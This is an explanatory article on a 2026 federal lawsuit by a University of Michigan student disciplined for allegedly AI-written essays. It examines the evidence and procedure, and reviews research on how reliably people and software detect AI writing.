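# The University of Michigan Lawsuit over Essays Judged to Be AI-Written

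## What happened before the student sued?

*Doe v. Regents of the University of Michigan* is a federal lawsuit over essays that university staff judged to be AI-written. An undergraduate filed it on 9 February 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, two months after the university found her responsible for academic misconduct. She denies using AI, and no court has decided whether she did. She says she has obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder, and that staff mistook traits of those conditions for signs of cheating.

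The student sued as "Jane Doe", the usual placeholder for a plaintiff who wants to stay anonymous. Almost everything the public knows about the events before the lawsuit comes from her complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. It sets out what the plaintiff says happened, which laws she believes the defendants broke and what she wants the court to do. The plaintiff's lawyers write it before the defendants have answered or anyone has tested the evidence, so its contents are allegations. A detail that appears in five news reports may still be a single allegation if all five took it from the complaint.

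A few details are slightly better supported. In July 2026 Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let Doe keep using a pseudonym, and Reason, the magazine that hosts law professor Eugene Volokh's blog, published excerpts from the order. The judge gave the filing date and the main punishments as background, without attributing them to Doe, but wrote that Doe "maintains" she has documented disabilities and "alleges" that staff could misread her style. Even the background is not a finding, since the judge did not need to decide any of it to rule on the pseudonym.

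### The parties, the course and the diagnoses

Doe sued four members of staff, according to *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, a Detroit News report republished by Government Technology that gives the fullest press account of the complaint. Two of them, the lead instructor and the graduate student instructor who accused her, taught the course. The other two, a coordinator and a deputy assistant dean, work for the Office of Student Academic Affairs (OSAA), which decides misconduct cases in the university's College of Literature, Science, and the Arts (LSA). The case title also names the Regents, the university's governing board. LegalReader's *UMich Student Files Lawsuit After Professor Raises AI Plagiarism Concerns* (2026), which relays a CBS News report, also lists the university itself as a defendant.

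A graduate student instructor is a graduate student who teaches and grades part of a course. Several outlets gave the accuser a higher rank. LegalReader's headline refers to a professor; El-Yaouti (2026), in *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*, refers to a "former professor"; and The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* refers to "professors". The lower rank is better supported. Carr (2026), in *University of Michigan sued by student accused of using AI*, a local television report, also wrote of a graduate instructor. The Independent may have used the plural partly because the lead instructor is a defendant, but in the Detroit News account all three accusations came from the graduate student instructor. The coverage does not report whether the lead instructor reviewed them before they went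 to OSAA.

The course was Great Books 191, which Government Technology describes as introductory-level. Each college at the university sets its own policy on misconduct involving AI, and individual professors decide how much AI use to allow in their classes. None of the press accounts gives the rule for Great Books 191, but Judge Michelson described the charge as "unauthorized" use, which implies that the course had some limit.

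Generalized anxiety disorder is excessive worry about many everyday matters that lasts for months and is hard to control. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves recurring intrusive thoughts, repetitive acts that a person feels driven to perform, or both. In a passage quoted by LegalReader, Doe's lawyers wrote that the two conditions limit her concentration, thinking and communication, and her dealings with people in "high-stress settings".

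### From the first notice to the finding

Doe alleges that the university knew about her conditions well before the course began. According to LegalReader, her lawyers say the university was notified through Services for Students with Disabilities "no later than" 7 February 2025. Offices of this kind arrange accommodations, which are changes to ordinary rules or procedures that give a disabled person equal access. Government Technology's looser wording could suggest that her treatment began that month, but the complaint gives only the latest date by which the university had allegedly been notified.

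On 19 September 2025, a few weeks into the autumn term, she received approval for accommodations in Great Books 191. The details are not public. The accommodations applied to the course, but her grievance is mostly about the disciplinary process OSAA ran after the accusations. She alleges that OSAA knew of her disabilities but did not adjust the process for them.

The graduate student instructor filed the accusations that same term. Government Technology reports three, and LegalReader reports "no fewer than three". El-Yaouti writes that at least five essays were at issue, which is consistent with three accusations if some covered more than one essay. The Independent dates one accusation to November 2025. Doe alleges that the instructor based the accusations on a judgement of her writing style and on text that an AI had generated from her outlines.

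The student denied the accusation and provided documentation of her disabilities, along with what her lawyers call proof that she had not used AI. The Independent describes that proof as "unspecified", which makes the dispute hard to judge from outside. Early drafts or a document's edit history could be strong evidence, much stronger than a written assurance.

University of Michigan LSA's published procedures allow an instructor who suspects cheating to settle the matter directly with the student or report it to OSAA within two months of the incident. Under LSA's fuller version of these procedures, however, a case belongs with OSAA if the student could fail the course over it or already has a finding on file. OSAA then emails the evidence to the student and holds a video meeting in which a coordinator goes through the allegation and the student responds. The college presumes that the student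 is not responsible until the case is resolved.

The process centers on a live conversation about the accusation, a format Doe says she copes with badly. Her lawyers wrote that she has trouble with "live verbal defense, rapid processing, and adversarial questioning". Her clinicians had warned, according to The Independent, that she would need "disability-informed handling" in any disciplinary case. Neither phrase specifies a concrete adjustment, such as written questions or extra time to answer. It is unclear from the press accounts exactly what she asked OSAA for, or whether it offered her anything.

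On 10 December 2025, OSAA found that the student had committed academic misconduct. Michigan News Source's *AI on Trial* (2026) also dates the finding to December.

El-Yaouti dates the events a year earlier, with the essays in autumn 2024, a civil rights complaint in December 2024 and its dismissal in January 2025. This can't be right if the other dates are correct, because the university would have punished Doe two months before the February 2025 notice and nine months before she got accommodations for the course in question. LegalReader and The Independent both place accusations in autumn 2025. El-Yaouti's months match the other accounts, so El-Yaouti most likely just got the year wrong.

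### The sanctions and the No Record grade

According to Judge Michelson's summary, OSAA placed Doe on disciplinary probation and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. El-Yaouti's "academic probation" is probably a loose paraphrase, since American universities generally use that term for students whose grades are too low.

Doe's transcript also shows a "No Record" grade instead of an ordinary course grade. Several outlets list it with her punishments, but it may not be one. In the passage that Reason published, the judge named only the probation and the essay. The University of Michigan's *Transcript Guide* has no current grade called "No Record". The nearest entries are NR, for "No grade reported", and NRC, for "No Record COVID", a non-passing grade from the pandemic. In LSA's misconduct procedures, NR stands for "No Report", a "temporary, neutral grade" that an instructor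 enters when a course ends while a case is still open. Doe's grade is probably an NR under a slightly different name, though nobody has confirmed it.

If Doe's grade is an NR, it carries no credit and could become a failing grade. Under the grading rules of University of Michigan LSA, an NR that is still unresolved at the end of the fourth week of the student's next fall or winter term lapses to an E, unless the college has approved an extension. The E then counts as zero points in the student's average. For an autumn 2025 course, if the student was enrolled again that winter, the fourth week would have ended around the start of February 2026, within days of the lawsuit. There is no report that Doe's grade has lapsed or that the college extended the deadline, but the rule may help to explain why her lawyers wrote of "imminent" harm to her transcript.

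Reports differ on whether the university stopped Doe from graduating. The Independent reported that it had "blocked" her. EdScoop's *U. Michigan student accused of AI cheating sues for discrimination* repeated this and credited The Independent, so it adds no separate support. El-Yaouti also says she was blocked. The complaint, as quoted by Government Technology, uses the milder phrase "ongoing and imminent transcript and graduation harm". Michigan News Source wrote of harm to her "graduation timeline".

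LSA's procedures are consistent with both versions. A student with an open misconduct case cannot receive credit for the course or graduate until the instructor or OSAA resolves the case. OSAA had resolved Doe's case in December, but the published rules do not make clear whether the hold continues through an appeal. None of these outlets reports when she would otherwise have graduated, so it is hard to tell whether her graduation was actually blocked, and "threatened" is the safer word on the present record.

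The student asked to sue under a pseudonym, telling the court that claims of academic dishonesty would affect her ability to practise as a physician.

### The appeal and the civil rights complaint

Doe appealed OSAA's finding. Such appeals go to the college's Academic Judiciary Committee, according to *How the University of Michigan (UM) Regulates AI Use*, a page advertising LLF National Law Firm's services to accused students. The page lists procedural violations, significant new evidence and excessive sanctions among the acceptable grounds. If that list is complete, a student cannot appeal only because she thinks OSAA weighed the evidence wrongly. Doe's objections about accommodations and neutrality would fit under procedural violations more easily than her claim that she wrote the essays.

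Besides appealing, she wrote to the college's dean and the office of the university's president about disability discrimination, retaliation, harassment and what she saw as a lack of neutrality in OSAA's process. She also filed a joint civil rights complaint with the university's Equity, Civil Rights, and Title IX Office and the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces anti-discrimination law at schools and universities that take federal money. This administrative complaint was separate from the one that later opened the lawsuit.

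Hoodline's *U-M 'Chatbot' Crackdown Backfires as Ann Arbor Student Sues to Save Diploma* (2026) dates both the appeal and the civil rights complaint to 24 December 2025, and the federal office's dismissal of that complaint to 2 January 2026. These exact days should be treated with some caution, because Hoodline labels the article as AI-assisted and none of the other accounts gives them. But the article credits them to the complaint in the lawsuit and to CBS News, and they fit the months that El-Yaouti gives.

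If the dates are right, the federal office dismissed the complaint in nine days, over Christmas and New Year. Its reason is not public. The office can dismiss a complaint on procedural grounds without deciding whether discrimination took place, so the dismissal is weak evidence for or against the complaint.

The university's civil rights office conducted a review. Doe alleges that her appeal did not move forward during the review and that OSAA told her the sanctions would remain in place. She could resubmit the contested essays, but the graduate student instructor who had accused her would grade them. In the complaint, her lawyers called the instructor the "gatekeeper for grading and remedial work".

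LSA's procedures forbid an instructor to impose a penalty or demand remedial work before a case is resolved. That rule probably didn't help Doe, because it applies only until OSAA decides, and OSAA had decided on 10 December. By her account, she had two ways to replace the No Record grade. She could pursue an appeal that wasn't progressing, or redo the essays for the instructor who had already concluded three times that she was cheating. Instructors ordinarily grade resubmitted work in their own courses, as the university may point out, but Doe objects that an instructor who has accused a student can't grade that student's work neutrally.

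### What she asked the court for

Doe sued on 9 February 2026, under two disability statutes, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Rehabilitation Act, and under the constitutional right to fair procedure. Hoodline, drawing on Michigan Lawyers Weekly, has the most detailed list of her requests, and Government Technology and El-Yaouti confirm most of it. She wants:

- damages, in an amount that she has not specified;
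- an order that keeps new negative entries off her transcript and, by El-Yaouti's account, removes those already there;
- a halt to further academic penalties while her appeal is undecided;
- a bar on the university's sharing the disciplinary finding with others;
- a prompt appeal, under a procedure that takes her disabilities into account.

Much of this would keep her record unchanged while other people make decisions. A court grants such protection during a case through a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side until the case ends. Doe argues that the court should act early because the finding and the No Record grade harm her for as long as her appeal is stalled, and that money could not fully repair the harm even if she eventually won.

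The student is asking for a fairer hearing inside the university, and for protection until she gets one. None of her reported requests would have the court decide who wrote the essays, so even if she won all of them, the university could still find against her again.

The university has said almost nothing publicly about the case, and its assistant vice president for public affairs told the Detroit News that it does not comment on pending litigation. Federal student privacy law, which LSA says it follows in handling misconduct files, would also limit what the university could release about Doe. Her lawyer did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The press accounts of February 2026 therefore omit OSAA's reasons for its finding and include the instructor's only in the fragments that Doe's lawyers chose to quote.

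## What evidence was used to conclude that she had used AI?

According to Doe's lawyers, the graduate student instructor judged that her essays read like AI writing and supported that judgement with text generated by an AI. The instructor allegedly gave the AI Doe's own outline and some instructor feedback, then compared its output with her essay. In a passage quoted by The Independent, the lawyers call the style judgements "subjective" and the comparisons "self-confirming".

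The public has only the complaint's account of this evidence. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) quotes parts of Judge Michelson's July order that include the charge and the punishment but not the university's reasons. The instructor's reports to OSAA and OSAA's decision letter would resolve many of the questions below, and either could still become an exhibit in the lawsuit.

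Doe's lawyers may also have left out some evidence. They wrote that the accusations rested "heavily" on style and comparisons, which leaves room for other evidence. Cal State Fullerton tells its faculty that other observations can support a report, such as a student remembering little of the paper and being unable to explain its vocabulary. None of the coverage mentions anything like that about Doe.

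No report names a commercial AI detector. A summary line in Government Technology says a writing style was "falsely flagged", which might suggest software, and The Independent mentions the poor record of detection tools, but neither outlet reports that anyone ran a detector on the essays.

A detector score would have been weak evidence under Michigan's own guidance. The University of Michigan tells instructors that tools such as Turnitin and GPTZero "cannot provide definitive proof of cheating" and that false positives are likely. University of Michigan CRLT's *Academic Integrity, GenAI*, a page from the university's teaching center, directs instructors to an IT article with the same message. These warnings apply at least as well to a comparison that an instructor makes by hand with a chatbot, because researchers have measured the error rates of some detectors but nobody has reported one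 for this method.

### The instructor's judgement of her style

The Independent quotes two fragments from the accusation, which it dates to November 2025. The instructor was "immediately suspicious" of the paper and found its AI-like style "unmistakable". These fragments show how sure the instructor was but don't identify anything in the essay that another reader could check. A quotation that appears nowhere in the assigned book would be much stronger evidence than a formal tone, because plenty of students write formally and few invent quotations.

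According to the coverage, Doe's clinicians named formal tone, meticulous structure, stylistic consistency and highly organized presentation as traits that people might misread as artificial. Doe's case partly depends on the instructor having cited the same features. The instructor may have done so, but no published passage from the accusations confirms it. If the instructor's reports turn out to rest on something else, such as an invented quotation in an essay, Doe's argument about misread traits would be much weaker.

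Doe's lawyers also quote a public post by the instructor: "I fear that grading has made me paranoid and inclined to see AI everywhere." The Independent gives no date or context. The lawyers presumably want the court to read the post as an admission of bias. It could also be a weary joke, or the worry of a grader trying to correct for that tendency.

If the post was sincere, the instructor's suspicion is weaker evidence that Doe used AI, because a grader who sees AI everywhere will suspect many human-written essays as well as AI-written ones. But the post can't show that the instructor was wrong about Doe, since even a paranoid grader will sometimes be right. How often graders in general are right is a question for research on recognising AI writing.

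OSAA may have weighed Doe's behaviour as well as her prose. Her documentation also listed "heightened distress during oral confrontation" among the traits that people could mistake for dishonesty, and her lawyers wrote that the defendants treated her "traits and limitations as evidence of guilt". The quoted passages contain no direct allegation that the coordinator counted visible distress at the meeting against her.

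### How the comparison worked

Government Technology's account of the complaint gives the outline of the method. Step by step, it seems to have gone like this:

1. The instructor took Doe's outline for an essay, together with instructor feedback.
2. The instructor gave both to an AI, which generated a text.
3. The instructor compared that text with the essay Doe had submitted and found similarities.
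4. The instructor presented the similarities to OSAA as evidence that Doe had used AI.

It isn't clear which AI the instructor used, what the prompt asked for, how many times the instructor ran it, or whether "similar" meant similar ideas, organisation or sentences. The number of attempts matters because a chatbot usually gives a somewhat different answer each time, so someone who runs a prompt ten times can pick the closest match and leave out the other nine.

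It is also unclear how much of Doe's work went into the prompt. Government Technology mentions her outline and the feedback, but the passage LegalReader quotes refers to her "own outlines and content". If "content" means notes, the discrepancy matters little, but if it includes sentences from the finished essay, the output would almost certainly match the essay closely, and the match would give OSAA almost no evidence that she had used AI.

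Universities sometimes compare a student's work with a chatbot's. According to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*, a Yale committee found that a business student had used AI on an exam, citing strong similarities between his answers and ChatGPT's. Cal State Fullerton's examples include an instructor who typed the assignment question into ChatGPT and got an answer "nearly identical" to the student's.

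The Fullerton instructor entered only the question, so ChatGPT had to come up with its own argument. It would be at least a little surprising if a student working alone made the same argument in the same order, though an obvious question may lead everyone to obvious answers. Michigan's alleged method included the student's outline in the prompt. The argument and its order would then come from the student, so finding them in the AI's text would be no surprise.

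### Is the method circular?

Suppose a student outlines an essay on the *Iliad*, arguing that Achilles' anger is really grief and listing four scenes, in order, as support. The instructor suggests ending with Priam's visit to Achilles' tent, and the student does. An AI given the same outline and advice will probably make the same argument, go through the scenes in the same order and end in the tent. The two essays will look alike even if the student didn't use AI.

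Doe's lawyers call this a "circular methodology". A likelihood ratio can test how serious the problem is. It compares how often a piece of evidence would turn up if the accusation were right with how often it would turn up if the accusation were wrong. A ratio of 1 means the evidence supports neither conclusion, and a ratio of 10 or more means it is quite strong.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Say that noticeable overlap appears 90% of the time when an AI wrote the essay, and 75% of the time when the student wrote it from the same outline. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2. Say also that before making the comparison, the instructor thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI wrote the essay. For 100 essays under that level of suspicion, the results would be:

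| | AI-written | Student-written | Chance that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 essays | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Essays that overlap with the AI's text | 18 | 60 | about 23% |
| Essays that do not overlap | 2 | 20 | about 9% |

A match raises the suspicion only from 20% to about 23%, while a failure to match, shown in the bottom row, cuts it by more than half. With these numbers, the comparison would be better at clearing students than at identifying those who used AI.

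"Circular" is a little too strong, because a circular argument reaches the same conclusion whatever the facts are, and this comparison could have come out in Doe's favour. "Weak" would be a better word, at least for overlap of this general kind. The method would become circular in practice if the instructor explained away every failure to match, for instance by assuming that the student had reworded the AI's text. There is no report of whether any of the comparisons failed to match, or of what the instructor would have concluded if one had.

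The instructor made three accusations, covering at least five essays by El-Yaouti's count, but additional essays strengthen the evidence only slowly. If all five essays matched and each match counted separately, the combined ratio would be 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5, and the suspicion would rise from 20% to about 38%. Even this overstates the increase, because a student who follows her outlines closely will probably do so every time, which makes each match after the first less informative.

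The result also depends heavily on the instructor's initial suspicion. Someone who finds a style "unmistakable" might begin at 90% rather than 20%. The same match would then raise the suspicion only to about 92%, but it would feel like confirmation even though nearly all of the suspicion came from the style judgement. This seems to me the most reasonable reading of the lawyers' word "self-confirming".

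Chatbots tend to write formal, tidy prose. The instructor may also have counted these qualities twice, first as a reason to suspect the essay and then as similarities to the AI's text.

### What would make a comparison convincing?

The method could still produce good evidence if the two texts shared something that the outline and feedback did not explain, such as the same odd metaphor, a long run of identical words, or the same mistake about the plot. To use invented numbers again, if such a match appeared in 30% of AI-written essays and 1% of student-written ones, the likelihood ratio would be 30. A single match would then raise the probability of AI use from 20% to about 88%.

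Even here the instructor would need to rule out a common source. A mistake about the plot might come from a popular study guide that the student had read and that was also in the AI's training data. But such evidence would make the university's case much stronger than it appears in the complaint, and Doe's lawyers would have had little reason to quote it.

A student can also contest the comparison more easily than an AI detector's result. A detector typically gives a score with little explanation, but she can read the comparison output and point out line by line which similarities came from her own outline.

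To find out how often human-written essays resemble AI versions this closely, the instructor could run the same comparison on essays from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, or on others known to be human-written, if their outlines and feedback survive. The instructor would use the same AI and prompt, and someone who didn't know which essays were under suspicion would judge the similarity. The less often the old essays resembled their AI versions as closely as Doe's did, the stronger the evidence against her would be.

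This would take a fair number of essays, because even if none of 30 old essays matched, the true rate of innocent matches could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A full test would also need essays known to be AI-written, to measure how often those match. It would be quicker to give the AI only the assignment question, without the outline, and see how much of the resemblance remains. None of the press accounts mentions the instructor or OSAA running either test.

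The comparison also assumes that the outline was the student's own. If a student had an AI write the outline and then wrote the essay herself, the method could not detect the AI use.

### What Doe offered in reply

The only detail LegalReader adds about the proof Doe gave the university is that it was written, which could mean dated drafts or a letter of denial.

She also submitted medical documentation, which could at most explain why an essay she wrote herself might look machine-made. That would weaken the judgement based on style, but it wouldn't show who wrote the essays.

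The college now points instructors towards evidence about how a student wrote a text. University of Michigan LSA's *Resources for Instructors*, which includes dates for autumn 2026, lists the tool Process Feedback as an "alternative to plagiarism or AI detection". It lets teachers and students look at the writing process. The page may not have listed the tool a year earlier. Nobody has reported whether Doe had a record of her writing process or whether OSAA asked for one.

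OSAA could also have looked for technical evidence. The University of Michigan's *Academic Integrity and Generative AI* explains that the university's information security staff help colleges investigate misconduct when necessary. There is no report that they took part in this investigation.

### Which rule did she allegedly break?

Michigan has no university-wide rule on AI misconduct, so the answer depends on what the college and the instructor decided. According to LLF National Law Firm, the university urges instructors to state in the syllabus which uses of AI they accept, and LSA provides templates for these statements.

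To prove misconduct at Michigan, OSAA therefore has to show both that a student used AI and that the course prohibited that use. One instructor may forbid AI altogether while another lets students use it to fix their grammar. Judge Michelson described the charge against Doe as using AI "to write course papers", which suggests something more serious than correcting grammar. But comparing an essay with AI output is a poor way to tell these uses apart. An essay that a student wrote from her outline and then polished with a chatbot might resemble the AI's version about as much as one the chatbot wrote from scratch.

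### How OSAA decides a case

Instructors can settle some cases themselves, but only if the student accepts responsibility. In those cases, the penalty can't be harsher than a zero on the assignment, according to LLF National Law Firm. A student who denies the charge, as Doe did, can expect the case to go to OSAA unless the instructor drops it.

University of Michigan LSA encourages faculty and staff to consult OSAA before they report a student, so the same office may informally advise an accuser and later judge the accusation. This gives some context to Doe's complaint that OSAA was not neutral, although students can also contact the office with questions, and it isn't known whether her instructor consulted it.

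One official, rather than a panel, seems to make the decision. LLF National Law Firm writes that a Coordinator of Academic Integrity, or someone the assistant dean designates, decides based on a meeting with the student, which a member of the LSA Honor Council may also attend. Doe's lawsuit is consistent with this, since she is suing an OSAA coordinator and a deputy assistant dean.

OSAA usually emails the evidence before the meeting, so Doe may have received the comparison outputs in time to point out which similarities came from her outline. It is unclear from the coverage whether she received them, how long she had them, or whether she raised the circularity argument at the time.

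The public procedures from University of Michigan LSA don't state a standard of proof, meaning how sure OSAA has to be. Cal State Fullerton uses "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. If OSAA used that standard or a stricter one, the 23% in the invented example would fall far short. To get from 20% to just over 50%, the evidence as a whole would need a likelihood ratio above 4. The comparison has a ratio of 1.2, so the rest of the evidence would need a ratio of more than 3.

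LSA does not seem to favour heavy punishment. University of Michigan LSA's *Faculty Academic Integrity Guide* cites research suggesting that harsh sanctions don't deter misconduct, and a reflective essay fits that view. LLF National Law Firm's *University of Michigan*, an older page, says that in 2018 the dean's office let the instructor choose a penalty after a finding of misconduct and could add college-level sanctions such as probation. If this procedure still applies, it may explain why Doe's accuser kept control over her resubmitted essays.

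According to the same page, students have two weeks to appeal from the date on the decision letter. If the letter was dated 10 December, the day of the finding, her deadline would have been 24 December, the date Hoodline gives for her appeal. This match makes Hoodline's date a little more credible.

Under the 2018 rules, a student could not appeal simply by arguing that the decision was wrong, which would rule out arguing that the comparison outputs prove little. Strong bias was a separate ground for appeal, and new evidence counted only if the student could not have presented it earlier. Running the comparison on old essays after the finding might not help her either, since the committee could reply that she should have done it before the meeting. The law firm says the committee almost never reverses a decision, but the firm gives no figures and makes its money from students who want help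 before they reach an appeal.

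## How reliably can people or software recognise AI writing?

Most readers, including most teachers, do only slightly better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. A minority who use chatbots heavily do much better, and by late 2026 the best software almost never flagged a human text by mistake. A person judged Doe's essays, so human accuracy matters most in this case.

### Teachers and other readers

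*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In one, 63 university lecturers read academic passages resembling German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI passages and 64% of the human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human passages for AI writing. In another, 60 trainee teachers sorted essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils and got 49.9% right, about the same as guessing.

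Across the studies of personal statements, manuscripts and essays, Ramos puts average accuracy at 58% and concludes that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI writing. That may be slightly too pessimistic. Two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. But Ramos bases the margin of error on the number of readers rather than the number of judgements, so no result from a study with two readers could have shown better-than-chance skill.

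Real admissions essays are probably closer to Doe's coursework. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) gave five admissions officers at an American master's programme up to 100 essays each. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had classified half of the essays as AI-written. Given one essay from each half, the officers would have ranked the one classified as AI-written as more suspicious about 70% of the time. When an officer leaned towards thinking an essay was AI-written, GPTZero had also classified it that way in 68% of cases, so nearly a third of the officers' suspicions were about essays that were probably written by humans.

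That is a likelihood ratio of about 2. It would raise a 20% suspicion to about 35%, more than the invented outline comparison did but still well short of "more likely than not".

Suspicion also seems to affect marks. The officers gave lower quality scores to essays they suspected, and the difference remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for an automated measure of quality and for whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI-written. The difference between essays rated least and most suspicious was about half a point on a six-point scale. This gives some support to Doe's objection to having her accuser grade her resubmitted essays, though the experiment didn't test how readers treat a suspected student's later work.

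### Why some readers do much better

A few people are very good at recognising AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and chatbots wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

Inexperienced readers judged only the first batch of articles. Four people who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five who often used chatbots for writing or editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Those five then read the other batches, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

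On average, the inexperienced readers rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the experts' 4.4. Doe's instructor, who allegedly found an AI-like style "unmistakable", could therefore belong to either group.

The difference probably comes from practice on texts of known origin. Someone who edits chatbot output every day reads many sentences they know came from an AI, and learns to recognise its patterns. A grader seldom finds out whether a suspicion about an essay was right.

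In their explanations, the experts mentioned vocabulary most often (53%), then sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). They looked for words that chatbots overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", for lists of three items, and for quotations in which every speaker sounds alike. These cues could also mislead them, because people use words like "crucial" too.

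Inexperienced readers relied on broader impressions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and attributed neutral prose to AI, which accounts for many of the human texts they wrongly judged to be AI-written. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. The formal tone that Doe's clinicians described is similar to the cues that misled these readers.

Individual experts were much less reliable than the five voting together. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch, and another missed all 30 AI articles in a batch written by a chatbot told to avoid the usual signs. The vote worked because the five noticed different things, but a university instructor usually judges alone. Russell and colleagues also recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had performed very well, and tested the group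 on professionally edited journalism, so it's unclear how well the result applies to a typical instructor reading student essays.

### How detectors work

An AI detector gives a text a score, and whoever runs it chooses a cutoff above which the text counts as AI-written. Lowering the cutoff reduces the miss rate, the share of AI texts that the detector fails to flag, but raises the false positive rate, the share of human texts that it flags.

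Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the words that actually follow had a geometric average probability of 1 in 20, the text has a "perplexity" of 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much predictability varies over the text. These detectors can mistake human writing for a chatbot's because people sometimes write predictably too, especially in a formulaic genre or with a small vocabulary.

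Other detectors are classifiers, which are neural networks trained on texts of known origin to tell human writing from AI writing. A classifier can use many patterns besides predictability, but it's hard to tell which of them produced a given score. Epoch AI, a research group, describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, and its competitor Pangram as a classifier. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI and train it further on similar texts.

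People can also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text, though this used to work badly. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on the same sample of documents with the same instructions. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged whether a human or AI wrote the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. A chatbot's verdict in autumn 2025 would therefore have been fairly weak evidence, like the comparison that Doe's instructor allegedly made.

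### How often do the best detectors go wrong?

Researchers can measure false positives quite cleanly with texts from before ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels, and matching texts by four AI models. In June 2026, Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 well-known authors and text from three 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

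Desai and colleagues tested student essays as part of a collection of 9,687 human texts in English, and Isley and colleagues tested their detectors on real applicants' essays from 2020 to 2022. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested student essays.

The table gives the results for the two detectors that appear most often. The miss rates cover only text that an AI wrote in full, with no attempt to disguise it. A dash means the researchers did not measure the rate.

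| Test | Pangram: false positives | GPTZero: false positives | Pangram: misses | GPTZero: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0.7% | 1–3% | 0.3–3% |
| Isley and colleagues | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | – | – |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 3% | 15–16% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Desai and colleagues | 0% | – | 3% | – |

Even with no errors in 9,687 texts, the true error rate for similar texts could be as high as about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram, which is a reason for some caution, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, got nearly the same result.

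The admissions data also support the detectors. GPTZero flagged almost nobody before ChatGPT came out, but by 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. That jump would be hard to explain if the detector were mostly reacting to formal or tidy human prose, since applicants presumably wrote formally in 2020 as well.

On unedited text of a few hundred words, the best AI detectors are far more accurate than the lecturers and admissions officers, and at least as accurate as the best human readers. The common claim that AI detectors don't work is therefore out of date for these products. Michigan's warning that false positives are likely is also too pessimistic about them, though it still applies to many others.

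Either side in Doe's case could still run her essays through a current detector. Suppose, as before, that the initial probability that AI wrote them is 20%. If the detector misses 3% of AI texts and correctly identifies nearly all human ones, a "human" result would lower that probability to below 1%. A flag would be strong evidence against her, unless there were good reason to think that the detector tends to mistake her style for AI writing. Neither result would be conclusive, because people can disguise AI text and the detector may flag a student's own draft that AI only polished.

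### Disguised and lightly edited text

Detectors do much worse when someone tries to hide the AI's style. When Epoch AI showed each AI model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detector Pangram missed 10% of the results and GPTZero missed 11%. Both missed about a quarter of the scientific writing.

"Humanizers", programs that reword AI text to evade detectors, can make detectors even less reliable. In the 2025 tests by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI texts reworded by a humanizer called StealthGPT in most categories, but Pangram missed few. In 2026 Karr and colleagues tested another humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the reworded texts. A "human" result is therefore weak evidence that a student wrote the text if the student may have used such a tool.

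To test text that a person writes and an AI then improves, the same researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the old abstracts. Pangram had flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% of the rewritten versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers asked the AI for better, more human-sounding prose, not just corrected grammar, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a student who uses AI only to correct mistakes.

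Karr and colleagues call flags on AI-polished essays a danger to honest students. If a rule bans all AI help, a detector is right to flag a polished essay. Where students may use AI to polish their own drafts, though, the flag is nearly useless as evidence of cheating, because a detector responds to the wording and can't show whose argument it is. A student who openly has an AI tidy up a draft runs a greater risk of being flagged than one who has an AI write the whole essay and then pays for a humanizer.

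Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. They suggest that the detectors react to the long words and academic vocabulary common in the humanities, which would be worrying for a Great Books course. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so unless humanities prose changed a great deal in ten years, it is more likely that many recent authors used AI.

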